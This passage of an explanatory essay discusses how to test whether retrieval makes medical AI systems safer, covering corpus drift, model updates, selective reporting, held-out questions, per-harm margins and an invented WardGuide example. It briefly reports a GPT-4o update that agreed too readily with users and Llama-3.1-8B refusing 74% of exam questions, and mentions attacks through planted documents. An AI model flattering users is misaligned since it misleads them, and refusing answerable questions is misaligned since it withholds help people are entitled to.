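Medical tests with a single guideline and with 23.9 million articles gave opposite results, which suggests that the effect of retrieval can reverse when the corpus changes. Vollmer and colleagues repeated their single-guideline experiment with a second guideline, on jaw necrosis, and measured a gain of 1.07 points over 20 questions. This is encouraging, but both guidelines are German and share a specialty and an official format. They treat the result as preliminary and don't extend it to other specialties or languages.

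A corpus can also change or become outdated after the test. New documents may push the right passage out of the top five, and an old document may become wrong when medical advice changes. Rerunning a fixed set of questions after each update would reveal the displaced passages, but finding the outdated documents also requires updating the reference answers.

### New versions of the model

Different versions of a model can share a name. Moëll and colleagues tested two releases of Claude 3.5, from July and October 2024. The later release scored higher on two parts of the benchmark and lower on the other two, and its emergency medicine score fell from 94.6% to 90.7%. They expect hospitals will need to run such tests before each update.

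Vollmer and colleagues expect the accuracy benefit of retrieval to shrink as models improve. If a new model already answers nearly every question correctly without retrieval, good passages can help it little, but it can still repeat errors from bad ones. Retrieval could then lower accuracy even if the search and the corpus stay the same.

A test result can also depend on how testers access the model. Moëll and colleagues mention an update that made GPT-4o agree too readily with users of the chat product. The API version didn't have this fault, so testing only that version would have missed it.

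### Other users

Specialists wrote the questions that Vollmer and colleagues used. A patient might not know the term that the search needs, and a failed search could leave the patient with a worse answer than the model would have given without documents.

The same response can also help one person and fail another. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 6.4% on the Swedish exam, largely because it refused to answer 74% of the questions and told the user to see a medical professional. That response is useless to a doctor but may be good advice for a patient with chest pain. If retrieval made the model answer more of these questions, its score on a test designed for doctors could improve while patients became less safe.

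### A gain of 13 points on a Swedish exam

Moëll and colleagues also tried retrieval with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on their medical exam. Accuracy rose from 52.15% to 65.57%, above the exam's 60% pass mark. But they caution that because they made the benchmark, they knew what kinds of question it contained and could add documents tailored to them. They don't think the experiment shows that retrieval improves medical understanding or makes a model safe for clinical use. The test would be stronger if someone who hadn't seen the questions chose the documents.

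The two percentages also appear to cover different sets of questions. The first matches 279 right answers out of 535, and the second matches 320 out of 488, so 47 questions seem to be missing from the run with retrieval. The gain on the shared questions could be from 8 to 18 points, depending on how many of those 47 the model got right without documents. The missing questions therefore can't explain the whole gain.

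Formatting might explain some of Gemini's higher score with documents. Moëll and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it didn't repeat the chosen option exactly, and the most common formatting error was leaving out the option's letter. If the prompt with documents made Gemini include the letter more often, its score would have risen even if its medical answers were no better.

A hospital would also have to consider other models. Without any documents, o3 scored 87.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 86.0%, so switching from Gemini to either one would have raised the score far more than adding retrieval to Gemini did.

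The published intervals are probably too narrow. Moëll and colleagues give GPT-4.1's score as 85.98% ± 1.52 and describe this as a 95% interval, but one standard error is already about 1.5 points ($\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14 / 535} \approx 0.015$). A 95% interval would be about ± 2.9 points, and wider if answers to follow-up questions about the same patient tend to be right or wrong together.

### Reporting the best of many results

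An operator who tries many configurations and reports the best one will usually overstate how well it works. Suppose all $k$ configurations have the same true accuracy $\mu$, each measured with standard error $\sigma$, and their scores have a correlation of $\rho$ because they answer the same questions. The best measured score will on average be about

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; z_k$$

where $z_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 configurations, $z_k$ is about 1.87. If their true accuracy is 70% and the test has 100 questions, the best one will score about 79% when their scores are independent and about 75% when the correlation is 0.71, even though it is no better than the others.

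In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) varied the number of passages given to two older models. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, Mistral's correctness was highest with ten passages and its citation recall with five. With one of the two search methods, citation precision was highest with two. Llama 2 did best on the same questions with four or five. Anyone who chose the number of passages and the measure after seeing the results could make the system look better than it would in use.

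Reporting results for every setting can show whether a conclusion depends on the setting chosen. Mistral's correctness on ASQA was 27.3% without documents. With documents found by the same search method, it was between 30.7% and 38.7% for every number of passages from 1 to 100. Retrieval therefore improved correctness regardless of the number of passages, though the size of the improvement depended on that number.

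Stopping early causes a similar problem. If a team checks its results five times, at equal intervals through the planned questions, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference when none exists.

Tuning on the test questions is harder to notice. A developer may read the answers the system got wrong, adjust the prompt or add a document, and run the test again. Each change may be sensible, but after many rounds the system fits those questions better than new ones. Moëll and colleagues cite a finding that gaming Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, could bring developers relative performance gains of up to 112% on the kinds of question asked there.

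### Plans, held-out questions and replication

A plan written before the test limits these choices. It should state the main measure, the configuration, the number of questions, the reasons for excluding an answer and the rule for stopping. If some tuning is necessary, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording what changed in each round, why, and how it affected the results. A plan can also bring inconvenient results to light, as when a check that Vollmer and colleagues had specified in advance showed that their blinding had failed.

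The operator can tune the system on one set of questions and then run the final version once on a set that nobody has used for tuning. Related questions, such as several about one patient, should all go into the same set. If the operator changes the system in response to the final results, the next test needs new questions.

An outside organisation can also keep the questions secret. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. It begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet help with testing retrieval systems that answer questions in text.

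NIST recommends that people who run structured tests with human feedback not be directly involved in developing the model they test. Independent researchers can go further and repeat an experiment with their own questions and software. Leto and colleagues did this for an earlier finding that adding random documents to the correct ones improved answers. In their experiments, the added documents made answers worse. The earlier finding may still hold for other models or settings, but it isn't enough reason for an operator to add random documents to a working system.

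### Setting a limit for each harm

To guard against a rise in rare, severe harms, the operator can decide before the test how large an increase in each harm they would tolerate. For harm $h$, let $\delta_h$ be this margin and $U_h$ the upper 95% confidence limit on the increase that retrieval causes. The system passes only if

$$U_h < \delta_h \quad \text{for every harm } h$$

This rule doesn't let a drop in mild errors offset a rise in dangerous ones, as a sum of expected harm can. In An and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose by about 9 points with retrieval, so it would fail under any margin smaller than that, however much retrieval improved its factual answers.

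Finding no significant increase isn't enough to pass, because a small test can miss a large increase. GPT-5 with the open pipeline wasn't significantly less accurate than the Custom GPT, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.41 to 0.21 points. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't set a margin for acceptable loss in advance. The open pipeline would pass with a margin of 0.5 points but fail with a margin of 0.3, so anyone who set the margin after seeing the interval could determine the result.

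It is easier to set a margin by starting from real use. Suppose an operator would tolerate at most 10 extra dangerous answers per million questions, and one question in 1,000 is a dangerous request. A million questions then include 1,000 dangerous requests, and 10 extra dangerous answers out of 1,000 is a margin of 1 percentage point. If the true rate of dangerous answers to these requests is 2% both with and without retrieval, the test needs about 2,400 dangerous requests in each condition to have an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

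An ungrounded system retrieves no documents, so the baseline success rate for attacks through them is zero. Showing that a retrieval-augmented system's rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent attempts if none succeed, or about 4,700 if one does.

Statistics can't determine how much harm is tolerable. NIST recommends consulting domain experts, users and affected communities when assessing risks, and these groups could help set the margins. If a harm is too rare or difficult to measure, NIST recommends documenting it and why it wasn't measured. The operator then shouldn't treat the system as having passed a test for that harm.

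### Writing a claim that the evidence supports

The table below sets out what a claim of greater safety should specify. The system, WardGuide 2.1, and all its results are invented.

| Part of the claim | WardGuide 2.1 |
|---|---|
| System and version | WardGuide 2.1, with the model release, prompt and search settings used on 1 September 2026 |
| Baseline | The same model release without documents, with a prompt written for that condition |
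| Corpus | The hospital's medicines handbook, August 2026 edition |
| Users | Nurses at the hospital who ask questions in English |
| Harms measured | Wrong answers; errors that could cause serious injury (margin 0.5 points); answers to unanswerable questions (margin 3 points) |
| Effect on wrong answers | Fell from 9.0% to 4.0% on 1,200 held-out questions that the handbook answers, a reduction of 5.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 6.7), with 94% coverage in both conditions |
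| Effect on serious errors | Fell from 0.5% to 0.4% on the same questions; upper limit on any increase 0.3 points |
| Effect on unanswerable questions | The share answered rose from 20% to 22% on 300 held-out questions; upper limit on the increase 5.5 points |
| Untested conditions | Patients, other languages, planted documents, what nurses do with the answers, and whether they would do better by reading the handbook themselves |
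| Events that require retesting | A new model release, a change to the prompt or search, a new edition of the handbook, a new group of users, a marked change in the questions asked, or a serious error in use |

WardGuide passes on serious errors but not on unanswerable questions, where the upper limit on the increase, 5.5 points, exceeds the margin of 3. The observed increase of 2 points in 300 questions could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that retrieval made the system worse at abstaining. If there is no true difference, a test with about 960 unanswerable questions would have an 80% chance of showing that any increase is below 3 points.

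Until someone runs that test, the hospital can't call WardGuide safer without qualification. It could write:

> When our nurses ask in English about something the August 2026 handbook covers, WardGuide 2.1 gives fewer wrong answers than the same model without the handbook. Any increase in errors that could cause serious injury is unlikely to exceed 0.3 percentage points. We have not shown that WardGuide is as safe as the model alone when the handbook has no answer.
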